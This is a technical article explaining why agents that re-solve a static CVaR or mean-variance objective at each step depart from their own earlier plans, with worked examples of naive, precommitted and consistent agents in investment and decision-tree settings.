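# How agents behave when they re-optimise a static CVaR or mean-variance objective at every step

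## The objectives, the agent and what counts as its plan

A decision-maker is time-inconsistent if the plan it judges best today is no longer best by the same standard at a later date, even though nothing unexpected has happened in between. Economists first described this in people who intend to save and then spend. It also arises when an agent (a person, a pension fund or a trading program) makes a series of decisions under risk and judges them by the distribution of final outcomes, because many common risk measures rank the remaining choices differently partway through the series than at the start.

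Conditional value at risk (CVaR) and the mean-variance criterion are both static objectives, meaning that each assigns one number to the whole distribution of final outcomes as seen from one moment. CVaR is the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes. The mean-variance criterion, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952 for choosing investment portfolios, weighs the expected outcome against its variance. An agent with later decisions to make may solve the same problem again at each step, using its current wealth and the time remaining. Each solution is a complete plan, and each can contradict the last. The agent carries out only the first step of each plan before replacing it, so its actual behaviour is the sequence of these first steps.

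### Scoring a distribution

Let Z be the final outcome in money, so that more is better. The CVaR of Z with tail share α is the average of the worst α fraction of outcomes. A small α expresses strong caution, and α = 1 brings back the ordinary mean. (Finance texts often quote the complement: a "95% CVaR" averages the worst 5%, which is α = 0.05.) For a continuous distribution, Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, write

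CVaR(Z) = E(Z | Z < k),

where k is the α-quantile, the value that Z falls below with probability α.

This formula breaks down when outcomes come in lumps. Take a gamble that pays +1 with probability 90% and −1 with probability 10%, and let α = 0.2. The 20% quantile is +1, the only outcome below it is −1, and the formula returns −1. Yet the worst fifth of outcomes consists of losses and gains in equal parts, and it averages 0. The general definition gets this right:

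CVaR(Z) = maximum over v of { v − E((v − Z)⁺)/α }.

The term (v − Z)⁺ is the amount by which Z falls short of v, or zero if there is no shortfall. Raising v slightly increases the first term by the same amount, and the second by that amount times the probability of a shortfall divided by α. Raising v therefore improves the score until the probability of a shortfall reaches α, so the best v is the α-quantile, the upper border of the tail. In the gamble the best v is 1, and the score is 1 − (0.1 × 2)/0.2 = 0.

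The mean-variance score is

E(Z) − (a/2)Var(Z),

where a > 0 is the agent's risk aversion. Some authors leave out the half. Vigna (2020), in *On time consistency for mean-variance portfolio selection*, writes the penalty as α times the variance, so that her α equals a/2 and has nothing to do with a tail share. The two scores also differ in what they count as risk. Variance treats a deviation upwards as heavily as one downwards, whereas CVaR takes no account of how good the outcomes above the tail are.

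### Naive, precommitted and consistent agents

The usual classification of agents comes from a model without risk, in Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Strotz asked whether a consumer who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time would keep to his plan if he could reconsider it later and all his expectations had come true. He generally would not, because he weighs a future pleasure by its distance from the present, and that distance shrinks as time passes. Only discounting at a constant rate keeps the relative weight of two future dates unchanged. With CVaR and mean-variance, the inconsistency comes from how risk is measured rather than from impatience, but Strotz's account of the possible responses still applies.

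At every date, a naive agent chooses the plan that is best from that date on and carries out the first part, without foreseeing that it will soon want a different plan. Strotz called such a consumer a "spendthrift". The label "naive" goes back to a 1968 paper by the economist Robert Pollak. *Mean-variance dynamic optimality for DC pension schemes* (Menoncin and Vigna, 2020) applies Pollak's naive individual to pension investment.

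A precommitted agent solves the problem once, at the start, and sticks to the solution even when it would later prefer another. This usually takes a binding device. Strotz's examples include Christmas savings clubs and insurance policies with poor returns. He also said that he took his own academic salary in twelve monthly payments rather than nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner.

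A consistent planner cannot commit to its later choices but foresees them. It treats them as a constraint and looks for what Strotz called "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Later authors recast this as a game between the agent's successive selves, so the consistent planner is also called an equilibrium or sophisticated agent. *Dynamic Mean-Variance Asset Allocation* (Basak and Chabakauri, 2010) derives the consistent plan for a mean-variance investor by dynamic programming, working backwards from the final date.

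The term "dynamically optimal" has two conflicting meanings in this literature. Basak and Chabakauri use it for the portfolios of their consistent planner. Vigna, following a 2017 paper by Pedersen and Peskir, uses it for the strategy of an investor who re-solves continuously, which is the naive strategy. Chen and Zhou (2022), in *Naïve Markowitz Policies*, reject the term because, they argue, no policy in a time-inconsistent problem is optimal from every date. They also decline to rank the three types because, they say, there is no common criterion for doing so. That seems right, but one can still ask whether each agent's actions produce the distribution of final outcomes (its realised risk profile) that it set out to obtain. This is a fair question for the naive agent because it did have such a distribution in mind.

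An agent using CVaR can also make its choices consistent by changing the objective to nested CVaR. To compute this, it takes the CVaR of the last step's reward, adds it to the reward of the step before, takes the CVaR of the sum, and works back in this way to the start. The result generally differs from the ordinary CVaR of the total reward. With α = 0.1, one round of the gamble above, which Gagne and Dayan also use, has a CVaR of −1. The nested CVaR of four rounds is therefore −4, as though the agent were certain to lose every time. The ordinary CVaR of the four-round total is about +0.88, because four losses in a row have a probability of one in ten thousand and nearly half of the worst tenth of totals are +2.

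Gagne and Dayan use "fixed CVaR" to mean the CVaR of the entire remaining return, recomputed at each stage with the same α. Past gains and losses do not change which option scores best, because they shift every possible total, and hence the CVaR, by the same amount. A naive CVaR agent uses this score, but a consistent planner could use it too. The two would differ in what they assumed about their own later decisions.

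### The re-solving procedure

For all three agents, a plan is a policy, which Chen and Zhou define as a map from time and wealth to a portfolio. With one risky asset, the plan specifies an exposure (the amount of money to hold in that asset) for every later date and every level of wealth the agent might then have.

1. With wealth x and time τ left, solve the static problem for the remaining period. The solution is a complete plan.
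2. Carry out the part of the plan that applies now, up to the next decision date.
3. Observe the new wealth.
4. Discard the rest of the plan and return to step 1 with the new wealth and the shorter time, until no time is left.

Chen and Zhou's naive investor solves the problem again at evenly spaced dates, and they then let the spacing shrink to zero. The calculation of the naive strategy is short when a formula for the precommitted plan exists. Menoncin and Vigna take that formula and replace the starting date and wealth with the current ones.

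Re-optimising at every step need not be the result of confusion. Vigna points out that the procedure resembles receding-horizon control, a standard engineering method in which a controller repeatedly optimises over a window of future time and applies only the first action. The engineering window usually keeps its length and slides forward, whereas the investor's window shrinks towards a fixed end date. A designer may deliberately choose such a method so that the controller can respond to new measurements. Under a static risk objective, the controller will also depart from its earlier plans when those plans had already provided for the new measurements.

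### Three mean-variance problems with the same start

"Solve the same problem again" is ambiguous for a mean-variance agent because it doesn't specify what stays the same. Three readings are common, and they lead to very different behaviour.

Under constant risk aversion, the agent maximises E(X) − (a/2)Var(X), where X is its final wealth and a is the same number at every date. Since variance is measured in money squared, a is measured in one over money. A constant a implies that the naive agent's exposure in money does not depend on its wealth. It would be odd for a millionaire and a pauper to have the same exposure, so Chen and Zhou also study risk aversion divided by wealth, where the agent uses a/x and x is its wealth when it solves the problem. This x is constant within each plan and changes only when the agent solves again. Under a fixed money target, the agent has no explicit a. It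 minimises variance among plans whose expected final wealth equals a given sum L, and it keeps the same L however its wealth changes.

The comparison uses one numerical example. The agent has wealth 1 and a horizon of T = 10 years. It can lend or borrow without limit at a riskless rate of r = 2%, and it can buy a risky asset with an expected return m = 6 percentage points above that rate and a volatility of s = 20% a year. It can trade continuously at no cost, and can keep trading even if its wealth is negative. Its risk aversion is a = 2, and the squared ratio of excess return to volatility is q = (m/s)² = 0.09.

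Chen and Zhou's formulas show that the penalty version and the target version have the same solution whenever a and L satisfy a certain equation. One can therefore express all three problems through the risk aversion A in force at the moment of solving:

| Formulation | What the agent keeps from one solution to the next | A, with wealth x and τ years left | A at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk aversion | the number a | a | 2 |
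| Risk aversion divided by wealth | the number a, rescaled by current wealth | a/x | 2 |
| Fixed money target | the expected final wealth L | (exp(qτ) − 1)/(L − x exp(rτ)) | 2, if L = 1.95 |

The first action of a newly solved plan is then an exposure of

m exp((q − r)τ)/(s²A),

which at the start comes to 0.06 × exp(0.7)/(0.04 × 2), or about 1.51. The agent borrows 0.51 and holds 151% of its wealth in the risky asset; this fraction of wealth is its risky share. The planned mean of final wealth is

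x exp(rτ) + (exp(qτ) − 1)/A = 1.221 + 0.730,

or about 1.95, against 1.22 from lending everything at the riskless rate. The planned standard deviation is the square root of exp(qτ) − 1, divided by A, which gives 0.60. As A is 2 in every row of the table, these figures hold for all three formulations, and so does the rest of the starting plan.

The plan itself has a simple form. With τ years left and wealth x it prescribes an exposure of

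(m/s²)(G exp(−rτ) − x), with G = 2.45.

According to Menoncin and Vigna, the precommitted investor acts as if trying to bring final wealth as close as possible to a constant target, here G, which lies above the planned mean L. Final wealth under the plan can approach 2.45 but never exceed it, and it has no lower bound. The chance of ending below zero is about 1.6%, and the worst 5% of outcomes average roughly 0.02. A mean-variance agent with a = 2 would therefore consider this plan the best available, even though an agent that cared about CVaR with α = 0.05 would see it as a near-total loss.

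A naive agent and a precommitted one both begin with an exposure of 1.51, because they have just solved the same problem. Under constant risk aversion, the equilibrium formula that Vigna reports gives the consistent planner an initial exposure of 0.61.

### Why the problem changes although the agent does not

The reason for the later disagreement is easiest to see in the law of total variance. Choose some intermediate date, say year five. Let M be the expected final wealth as the agent will then see it, and V the variance as it will then see it. From the start both are uncertain, since they depend on how the first five years turn out. The law states that

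Var(X) = E(V) + Var(M).

The variance at the start is thus the average variance remaining at a later date plus the variance of the conditional mean at that date. In the standard example, the plan's total variance is 0.365. Of this, 0.223 is the variance the agent expects to remain at year five, and 0.142, or 39%, is the variance of M.

At the start, the agent with constant risk aversion therefore maximises E(M) − (a/2)E(V) − (a/2)Var(M). At year five, M no longer varies across possible outcomes, so the Var(M) penalty disappears and the agent maximises M − (a/2)V. Its risk aversion and its knowledge of the market have not changed.

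The missing term affects the choice as well as the score. Judged from the start, a little more expected wealth in a bad state both raises the overall mean and brings that state closer to the others. Differentiating the starting objective shows that an extra unit of M in a given state, per unit of that state's probability, is worth 1 − a(M − E(M)). With a = 2, it is worth 1.5 in a state where M is 0.25 below its average, and 0.5 in a state where M is 0.25 above. An agent that has arrived in either state values it at exactly 1.

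Suppose the agent reaches year five in the state where M is 0.25 below its average, with wealth of 1.15 against an average of 1.51 under the plan. The starting plan prescribes an exposure of 1.60. If the agent solves again with a = 2, it finds an exposure of 1.06, lower by a factor of exactly 1.5, because it no longer has the extra reason to bring wealth in this state closer to wealth in the others.

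In the other two formulations, the coefficient or the constraint also changes. An agent that divides risk aversion by wealth has lost the same penalty, but it also solves with a new coefficient, 2/1.15 or about 1.74. An agent with a money target faces a tighter constraint. Its starting plan had to deliver 1.95 only on average over all the states of year five, and in the state described it delivered an expected 1.70. When the agent solves again from that state, its new plan must deliver an expected 1.95 from there.

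A plan reversal is a choice that departs from the agent's own earlier plan for the situation, though the agent has learned nothing the plan had not allowed for. The agent's choice of a 1.06 exposure at year five is a reversal because its plan specified 1.60 for that date and wealth. An outsider who records only the exposures sees a fall from 1.51 at the start to 1.06 five years later, and may take this for ordinary caution after disappointing returns. The same sale would not have been a reversal if the plan had specified 1.06. It might also have been a sensible response to news if the agent had meanwhile revised its estimate of the excess return, but Strotz excluded such revisions from his question by assuming that all expectations come true.

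The measured departure also depends on which earlier plan is used for comparison. A naive agent that solves the problem daily makes a new plan each day, and today's exposure will hardly differ from what yesterday's plan prescribed for today. These small departures add up over the years. The precommitted plan made at the start stays fixed, so it can be used to measure the total. This does not imply that the agent ought to have followed that plan, because at year five an exposure of 1.06 is the better choice by the agent's own objective.

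## Why a CVaR agent abandons its plan

A mean-variance agent revises its plan because part of the variance it set out to limit has already resolved by the time it decides again. A naive CVaR agent can also reverse its plan, even in a problem with only two decisions, although CVaR has no variance penalty and the tail share α stays the same at every decision. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example small enough to work through by hand.

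### The two-stage tree

The agent starts at A with α = 0.1 and can go left or right. Going left gives a reward of −4 for certain, which is worse than any outcome of going right. Going right gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and leads to a second decision, B, with probability 0.1. At B, going left gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1, while going right gives 0 for certain.

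| Choice at B | Outcomes seen from A | CVaR from A | Outcomes seen from B | CVaR from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −2 (1%), 1 (9%), 2 (90%) | 0.7 | −2 (10%), 1 (90%) | −2 |
| Right | 0 (10%), 2 (90%) | 0 | 0 (100%) | 0 |

From A, the worst tenth of futures is exactly those that pass through B. These futures average (0.01 × (−2) + 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = 0.7 if the agent plans to go left at B, and 0 if it plans to go right, so it leaves A planning to go left. When it reaches B, it applies the same α to the outcomes that remain. The worst tenth of outcomes for going left is now entirely the loss of 2, so the agent goes right instead.

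The loss of 2 had a probability of 1% at A, but at B it makes up the entire tail. The agent at B is in effect optimising for the worst tenth of the worst tenth, and an agent at A with α = 0.01 would rank the two plans as the agent at B does. Evaluated from A with the original α, the re-optimising agent's actual actions score 0, whereas its plan scored 0.7. In nine runs out of ten the agent collects its 2 and never visits B, so an observer of those runs would see no sign that it would abandon its plan.

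According to *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), a sequence of risk scores is time-consistent if, whenever one prospect scores no better than another in every situation that could have arisen by a later date, it also scores no better at the earlier date. In the tree, the plan to go left at B scores no better than the plan to go right in either later situation. If the agent has collected its prize, both plans score 2. If it has reached B, going left scores −2 and going right scores 0. Yet from A the plan to go left scores 0.7 higher, so the agent's scores are not time-consistent.

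### Holding or resetting the threshold

The conflict can be traced to the general definition of CVaR, which is the highest value of v − E((v − Z)⁺)/α over all thresholds v. An agent that wants the plan with the highest CVaR has to choose both a plan and a threshold. It can first find, for each v, the plan with the smallest expected shortfall, E((v − Z)⁺), and then pick the v that gives the best score. In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) use this split, which they trace to a 2011 paper by Bäuerle and Ott, to train agents on CVaR and related measures. The advantage is that finding the plan for a given v only requires minimising an ordinary expectation. As long as v stays fixed and the agent remembers what it has already gained or lost, the plan that minimises expected shortfall from the start also minimises it from every later state the agent might reach.

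In the tree, every v between 1 and 2 gives the best plan its score of 0.7. If the agent chooses v = 1 and keeps it on reaching B, going left falls short by 3 with probability 0.1, an expected shortfall of 0.3, while going right falls short by 1 for certain, so left is better. No outcome at B is above v, so each option's expected shortfall is v minus its mean. An agent that keeps its threshold is therefore risk-neutral at B and compares only the means, which are 0.7 for left and 0 for right.

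The naive agent solves the whole problem again at B, including the choice of v. Its best combination is now v = 0 and right. At this lower threshold, the possible gain of 1 counts no more than an outcome of 0, but the possible loss of 2 still counts in full, so left scores 0 − (0.1 × 2)/0.1 = −2. The ranking of the two options reverses at v = 2/9 (about 0.22), where their expected shortfalls are equal, and resetting v moves the agent from above this value to below it.

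### Carrying or restoring the tail share

The same reversal has an explanation that leaves v out and lets α change instead. It rests on a decomposition theorem which Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, attribute to Pflug and Pichler and to Chow and colleagues. For a given plan, let p(s) be the probability that the next state is s. Then

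CVaR_α(Z) = minimum over w of Σ p(s) w(s) CVaR_αw(s)(Z | s),

where the subscript is the tail share, the weights w(s) lie between 0 and 1/α, and their average under p is 1. The minimisation moves weight towards the states that hold the worst outcomes. Each state then has its own adjusted tail share, αw(s), which can be anything from 0 to 1.

Under the plan "left at B", the theorem gives B the largest weight it allows, 1/0.1 = 10, and gives the prize of 2 a weight of 0. The tail share at B is then 0.1 × 10 = 1. A CVaR with tail share 1 is the mean, so the formula yields 0.1 × 10 × 0.7 = 0.7, as before. Gagne and Dayan describe the precommitted agent as raising its tail share from 0.1 at A to 1 at B, which keeps its later evaluation consistent with the first. The naive agent resets the tail share to 0.1 at B. Left beats right there only if the tail share exceeds 0.3, so the naive agent abandons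 the plan and goes right.

For a given plan, the adjusted tail share at a state is the fraction of futures from that state that belong to the original tail. At B this share is 1, because all the futures from B are in that tail. Moghimi and Ku compute the share as the probability that the remaining return falls below v minus the return so far, with a correction when individual return values have positive probability. The threshold and the adjusted tail share therefore both describe how a later state fits into the starting distribution.

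They also work through a case with a less extreme change. An agent with α = 0.4 will be in one of two intermediate states, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The worst 40% of all outcomes includes half of the futures from the first state and a quarter from the second, so the adjusted tail shares are 0.5 and 0.25. Their probability-weighted average is 0.4. The average always equals α because the weights applied to α average 1, so a plan's tail share cannot rise above α in one state without falling below it in another.

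Several published algorithms used the decomposition to find plans by choosing, in every state, the option that is best at that state's adjusted tail share. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved that the decomposition gives the right score for a fixed plan but can fail to find the best plan, however finely the algorithm divides the range of tail shares.

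Let α = 0.5, and suppose the agent ends with 0 with probability 0.9 and otherwise faces a dispute. It can settle the dispute and lose 1, or fight, which loses 10 with probability 0.2 and wins 20 with probability 0.8. At the start, the plan to settle has a CVaR of −(0.1 × 1)/0.5 = −0.2, and the plan to fight has a CVaR of −(0.02 × 10)/0.5 = −0.4. Settling is better because the starting threshold is 0 and winnings above it don't count. Under that plan, every future with a dispute lies in the tail, so the adjusted tail share at the dispute is 1. With a tail share of 1, the agent compares means, which are 14 for fighting and −1 for settling. The adjusted tail share therefore gives the correct value for the plan to settle, but an agent that uses it to choose again at the dispute will fight. A recursion that picks the better option separately for each tail share gives a value of about −0.06, which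 no actual plan achieves.

Holding the threshold at 0 gives the right answer in this example, because the expected shortfall is 1 for settling and 2 for fighting. Hau and colleagues note that their result does not affect methods of this type. Moghimi and Ku therefore use the decomposition only to interpret a plan they found by other means.

### The direction of the departure

Reaching a state can be called bad luck if its adjusted tail share β is above α, because the future from there is then more likely to end in the original tail than it was at the start, and good luck if β is below α. The naive agent resets the tail share to α either way. CVaR rises with the tail share, from the worst case at 0 to the mean at 1, so the agent applies a more cautious score than the plan does after bad luck and a less cautious one after good luck.

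What this implies for the choice itself takes one more step. Suppose that the planned continuation X is the best available at tail share β, and that the naive agent prefers Y at a smaller tail share α. Then

CVaR_α(Y) ≥ CVaR_α(X) and CVaR_β(Y) ≤ CVaR_β(X).

The agent has improved the average of the narrower tail but accepted an equal or lower average over the wider tail. At B it gives up a mean of 0.7 to avoid a possible loss of 2. Gagne and Dayan's simulated agent shows the same tendency in a grid world when it turns back from its goal after unlucky steps.

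After good luck the inequalities hold with α and β exchanged, and the agent can become bolder than its plan. A problem in Gagne and Dayan's *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* illustrates this. An agent receives a reward of 1 only if it survives several steps, each with a 5% risk of ending with nothing. If three steps remain and α = 0.3, the precommitted agent's tail share falls to 0.26 after one successful step and to 0.22 after two. Ending with nothing is the worst outcome, so the 5% of futures that fail at the first step take up 5 of the tail's 30 percentage points. The other 25 belong to the 95% of futures that continue, which gives 0.25/0.95 ≈ 0.26. Gagne and Dayan call the resulting behaviour an inverted "house money" effect, because the precommitted CVaR agent takes less risk after a win, whereas a gambler who treats winnings as the casino's money takes more.

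Their problem involves no choice, but we can add one by giving the third step a second route, with a reward of 1.3 and a 10% risk of ending with nothing.

| Moment of evaluation | Tail share | Ordinary route | Riskier route |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.30 | 0.525 | 0.486 |
| At the third step, as the plan requires | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| At the third step, after re-solving | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

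The agent plans to take the ordinary route, survives two steps and then takes the riskier one. The routes have not changed, but their ranking reverses at a tail share of about 0.27. An agent that knew only its latest calculation would see no inconsistency, because every calculation used the same α.

The dispute shows why X must be the best continuation at tail share β. Reaching the dispute is bad luck by the definition above, because the tail share there is 1. The naive agent resets it to 0.5. Although this should make the agent more cautious, it abandons its plan to settle and fights, because settling now scores −1 and fighting scores (0.2 × (−10) + 0.3 × 20)/0.5 = 8. Its threshold has risen from 0 to 20, so the gain of 20, which previously counted for nothing, now dominates the score. We should therefore expect greater caution after bad luck when the plan's tail contained all the outcomes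 at stake, as at B, but it is not guaranteed when a later option offers a gain well above the starting threshold.

### Sums already won or lost

None of this depends on how much money the agent has gained or lost on the way. Let c be the sum accumulated so far and Z the uncertain remainder, so that the final outcome is c + Z. Write the threshold as v = c + u. Every shortfall (v − c − Z)⁺ then becomes (u − Z)⁺, and

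CVaR(c + Z) = maximum over u of { c + u − E((u − Z)⁺)/α } = c + CVaR(Z).

Hau and colleagues call this property cash invariance. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, call it translation equivariance and include it in their definition of a risk measure. A naive agent that arrives at B having won 100 therefore compares 98 with 100, and one that has lost 100 compares −102 with −100, so both go right.

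A precommitted agent does have to remember c, because it keeps the original threshold v and so counts the remaining outcomes as shortfalls when they are below v − c. Suppose that v = 1 and that one route to B had earned 0.9. The threshold for the remainder would be 0.1, which is below the turning point of 0.22, so the agent would plan to go right at B. After a route that had earned nothing, it would plan to go left. Methods that optimise static CVaR therefore usually add information to the state. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) adds a variable for the total cost so far, and Moghimi and Ku note that for CVaR a single number is enough, namely the threshold less the return so far, rescaled for any discounting.

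The naive agent therefore ignores its past rewards, which its original plan would have taken into account. If a pure CVaR agent with additive rewards changes its behaviour after a loss, the loss must have changed what it can still do. For example, the agent may have less time, be closer to a hazard or be unable to afford some of the options. Halving every remaining gain and loss would not alone change its behaviour, because CVaR(kZ) = k CVaR(Z) for any positive k, so the options would keep the same ranking.

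### When the agent keeps to its plan

With α = 1 the agent maximises the mean, and no reversal occurs because the overall mean is the average of the means in the later states. As α approaches 0, the score approaches the worst possible outcome, and Gagne and Dayan note that this limit is time-consistent too. Between these extremes, whether the agent reverses depends on the problem. In their tree, going left at B is the better plan from A whenever α is above 0.03, but it is the better choice at B only when α is above 0.3. An agent with α between these thresholds plans to go left, then goes right when it reaches B. Outside that range it keeps to its plan. The thresholds differ by a factor of ten because B has a probability of one in ten, so a tail share of 0.03 at A becomes 0.3 at B.

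In many problems, re-optimising does not change the agent's plan. Gagne and Dayan also fitted CVaR models to the choices of 792 people in a laboratory task with two successive decisions, and found that re-evaluating, precommitted and nested versions of CVaR gave equivalent results. They concluded that the task was too simple to tell the versions apart. A lack of reversals in one environment is therefore weak evidence that an agent plans consistently.

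For any α strictly between 0 and 1, however, one can build a tree that produces a reversal. A reversal occurs if the agent reaches B with probability α, going left at B fails with probability α, and the gain from success is smaller than the prize on the other branch but large enough to make the mean of going left positive. From A, the agent judges going left at B by its mean, but at B it judges the same move by the loss alone. Shapiro and Li cite a more general result about coherent risk measures, which satisfy four standard axioms, including one that rewards diversification. Among the coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, only the mean and the worst case can be built up stage by stage from conditional measures of the same kind.

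Shapiro and Li add a qualification that affects the worst case. A plan can be optimal at the start but poor in some later state if improving it in that state would not improve the starting score. For example, if the tree also includes a small chance of an unavoidable loss of 5, an agent at A that looks only at the worst case scores both plans for B at −5 and may adopt the plan to go left. At B, it compares −2 with 0 and goes right. This reversal does not lower the starting score, and the agent could have avoided it by breaking the tie in favour of the plan it would also want later. CVaR with a larger α produces similar ties wherever all the outcomes of a branch lie above the threshold.

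Another way to remove the conflict is to change the later scores. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) reports a 2016 result by Godin that, under technical conditions, the static CVaR objective is time-consistent with respect to a conditional CVaR whose level varies over time. The paper does not try to derive the sequence of levels, which it describes as non-trivial. Shapiro and Li go further by constructing later risk measures that make a given policy consistent, provided that no other policy is uniformly better. Their measures depend on that policy and on more than the distribution of outcomes. In practice, an agent can keep to its CVaR plan by carrying forward a threshold or a varying tail share, but it is then a precommitted agent.

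### Whether the later choice is merely better informed

Lin, Ren and Zhou (2022) observe in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* that under a static risk measure the best plan can become suboptimal at the next stage "simply because a new piece of information is revealed". One might take this as a defence of the naive agent, because it knows more at B than it did at A, and a choice based on more information should presumably replace one based on less.

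At B, the agent has learned that it will not receive the 2, but this news does not explain why its ranking changes. The agent had already planned to go left in this case, using the same odds of 0.9 and 0.1 that it faces on arrival. An agent with α = 1 receives the same news and still goes left. A reversal does require such news, because without it there would be no later state to judge separately. The ranking changes because the agent at A compared B's outcomes with the prize on the other branch, while at B it compares them only with one another.

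The agent at A has reason not to want a free choice at B, because that freedom lowers its score from 0.7 to 0. If the later choice were simply a better-informed version of the earlier one, the agent should welcome the freedom to make it. A certain payment lowers a CVaR by exactly the amount paid, so an agent at A that foresaw its own reversal would pay anything up to 0.7 to bind itself to going left. Once at B, it would pay anything up to 2 to escape the commitment. An agent that maximises the mean would make neither payment.

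A more persuasive defence is that the prize of 2 is now out of reach, so an agent at B has no reason to run a risk that looked acceptable only alongside outcomes that can no longer happen. This may well be right as a view about how to choose, but it is a claim about whether the standard at A or the one at B should count, which the agent's information doesn't settle.

Suppose instead that the agent had been certain the loss of 2 had a probability of 0.1, but learned on reaching B that the probability was 0.4. Going left would then have a mean of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, and going right would be better even at the tail share of 1 that the original plan implies. This new information would make even an agent committed to its starting objective change course.

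## Switching back and forth between plans

In the two-stage tree, the agent can reverse its plan only once, because every choice at B ends the problem. If it could return to an earlier state, it might make the same reversal many times, though it might still finish by luck or because time runs out. It might also postpone forever a step that all its plans depend on, if the best plan at every decision leaves that step for later.

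### A loop with a way back

We can construct an example by adding a move from B back to A in the two-stage tree, with α still at 0.1. At A the agent has one move, "go", which ends with a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and leads to B with probability 0.1. At B it can push on, which ends with a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 or −2 with probability 0.1, or it can give up 1.3 in reward to return to A.

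| Plan for B | CVaR from A | CVaR from B |
|---|---|---|
| Push on at the first visit | 0.70 | −2.00 |
| Go back once, then push on | 0.57 | −0.60 |
| Go back on every visit | 0.56 | −0.74 |

From A, each plan's score is again the mean outcome over the futures that pass through B, which are the worst tenth. Pushing on has the highest mean, 0.7, but at B it scores only −2. Going back costs 1.3 and returns the agent to A, where its best plan is worth 0.7, for a total of −0.6. The agent therefore goes back, planning to push on if it ever returns to B. Each time it does return, it makes the same calculation and goes back again, still planning to push on at the next visit, because money already lost does not affect a naive CVaR agent's choice.

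In the worst tenth of runs the agent makes 10/9 returns on average, since each return has a one in ten chance of leading to another. Its average reward from A in those runs is therefore 2 − 1.3 × 10/9, or about 0.56, compared with the 0.70 it planned. Its mean reward over all runs is also slightly lower, at 1.86 instead of 1.87. But its worst 1% of outcomes average −0.74, compared with −2 under its plan, so an agent at A with α = 0.01 would have preferred the loop.

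The agent moves from A to B and back again, but it reverses its plan only at B. When it returns to A, it still has the plan it had when it left B.

Whether the agent loops depends on the penalty for going back. Below 1.17, the agent already plans at A to go back, so it doesn't change its plan. Above 2.7, the penalty is too large even at B, and the agent continues as planned. It loops only between these values, and its behaviour gets worse as the penalty grows. Evaluated from A, its behaviour scores about −1 just below 2.7 and 0.7 just above it. A large enough penalty therefore works like one of Strotz's binding devices.

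A consistent planner would also go back on every visit, because going back scores −0.74 at B even when the agent knows that it will never push on. But the two agents have different expectations. If A also offered a guaranteed payment of 0.6, the naive agent would decline it because it expects a plan worth 0.7, whereas the consistent planner would take it.

This loop eventually ends because each attempt at A has a 90% chance of success. A known limit on the number of returns would also stop the postponement, since the agent would have to go forward on its last visit to B.

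### Re-solving more and more often

An investor who trades continuously could in principle discard a plan at every instant. But a plan followed for a single instant has no effect on wealth, so, unlike in the loop, there are no first steps to join end to end.

Chen and Zhou avoid this problem by starting with an agent that re-solves only at the start of each of 2ⁿ equal intervals and follows its latest plan until the next. As n grows, the intervals shrink and the wealth processes converge (in a weak mathematical sense) to a limiting process. Chen and Zhou define the naive policy as the rule for exposure that would generate this limit. They take the limit of wealth rather than of the plans because the plans may not converge.

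In the standard example with constant risk aversion, suppose the agent re-solves once a year. Its original plan sets its exposure at the end of the first year to 1.5 × (2.05 − x), where x is its wealth at that time. Re-solving at that point sets it to 1.41, regardless of x.

| Wealth after one year | Exposure under the old plan | Exposure after re-solving | Upper limit of final wealth in the new plan |
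|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 (one standard deviation below the mean) | 1.84 | 1.41 | 2.11 |
| 1.11 (the mean) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.45 |
| 1.40 (one standard deviation above the mean) | 0.98 | 1.41 | 2.80 |

After a good year the agent buys 0.43 more of the risky asset than its plan allowed, and after a bad year it holds 0.43 less. If a bad year follows a good one, the upper limit of its planned final wealth can rise and then fall again. Its exposure moves in the opposite direction to its wealth during the year and jumps back when the agent re-solves, which produces a saw-tooth pattern.

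The correction is always 1.5 times the difference between actual and expected wealth, which is smaller over shorter intervals. It is typically about 0.13 with monthly re-solving and 0.03 with daily re-solving. For their own problem, in which the target is proportional to wealth, Chen and Zhou prove more generally that the mean squared change in wealth between two solutions is at most proportional to the time between them. As the interval shrinks to zero, the saw-tooth vanishes, and exposure in the example declines smoothly from 1.51 to 0.75 over the ten years, although the upper limit in the agent's plans keeps moving.

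A change of plan therefore need not change the agent's trades. Each new plan differs from the last mainly in what it prescribes for later dates, and the agent replaces the plan before those dates arrive. When risk aversion is divided by wealth, the risky share follows the same smooth path from 151% to 75%, and the amount of money at risk rises and falls with wealth. Under a fixed money target, the risky share itself responds to wealth, even when the agent has just re-solved the problem. Noisy estimates can also make an agent trade erratically while it is still learning, so erratic trades do not prove inconsistency.

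Chen and Zhou call the limiting policy time-consistent because it is a single rule that does not depend on the agent's starting time or wealth. The term describes only the rule, since the agent that produces it still abandons every plan it makes.

### Selling an asset

The smooth limit relies on the agent being able to adjust its exposure by small amounts, which an owner who must sell a whole asset at once cannot do. Pedersen and Peskir (2016) study this case in *Optimal Mean-Variance Selling Strategies*. The price follows a geometric Brownian motion, the standard model in which percentage changes are random and independent, with expected growth μ and volatility σ. The owner has no deadline and maximises E(X) − c Var(X), where X is the sale price and c > 0 is the weight on variance. The owner solves the problem again at every new price. Bayraktar, Zhang and Zhou (2018) note in *Time Consistent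 Stopping For The Mean-Standard Deviation Problem* that this is Strotz's naive strategy.

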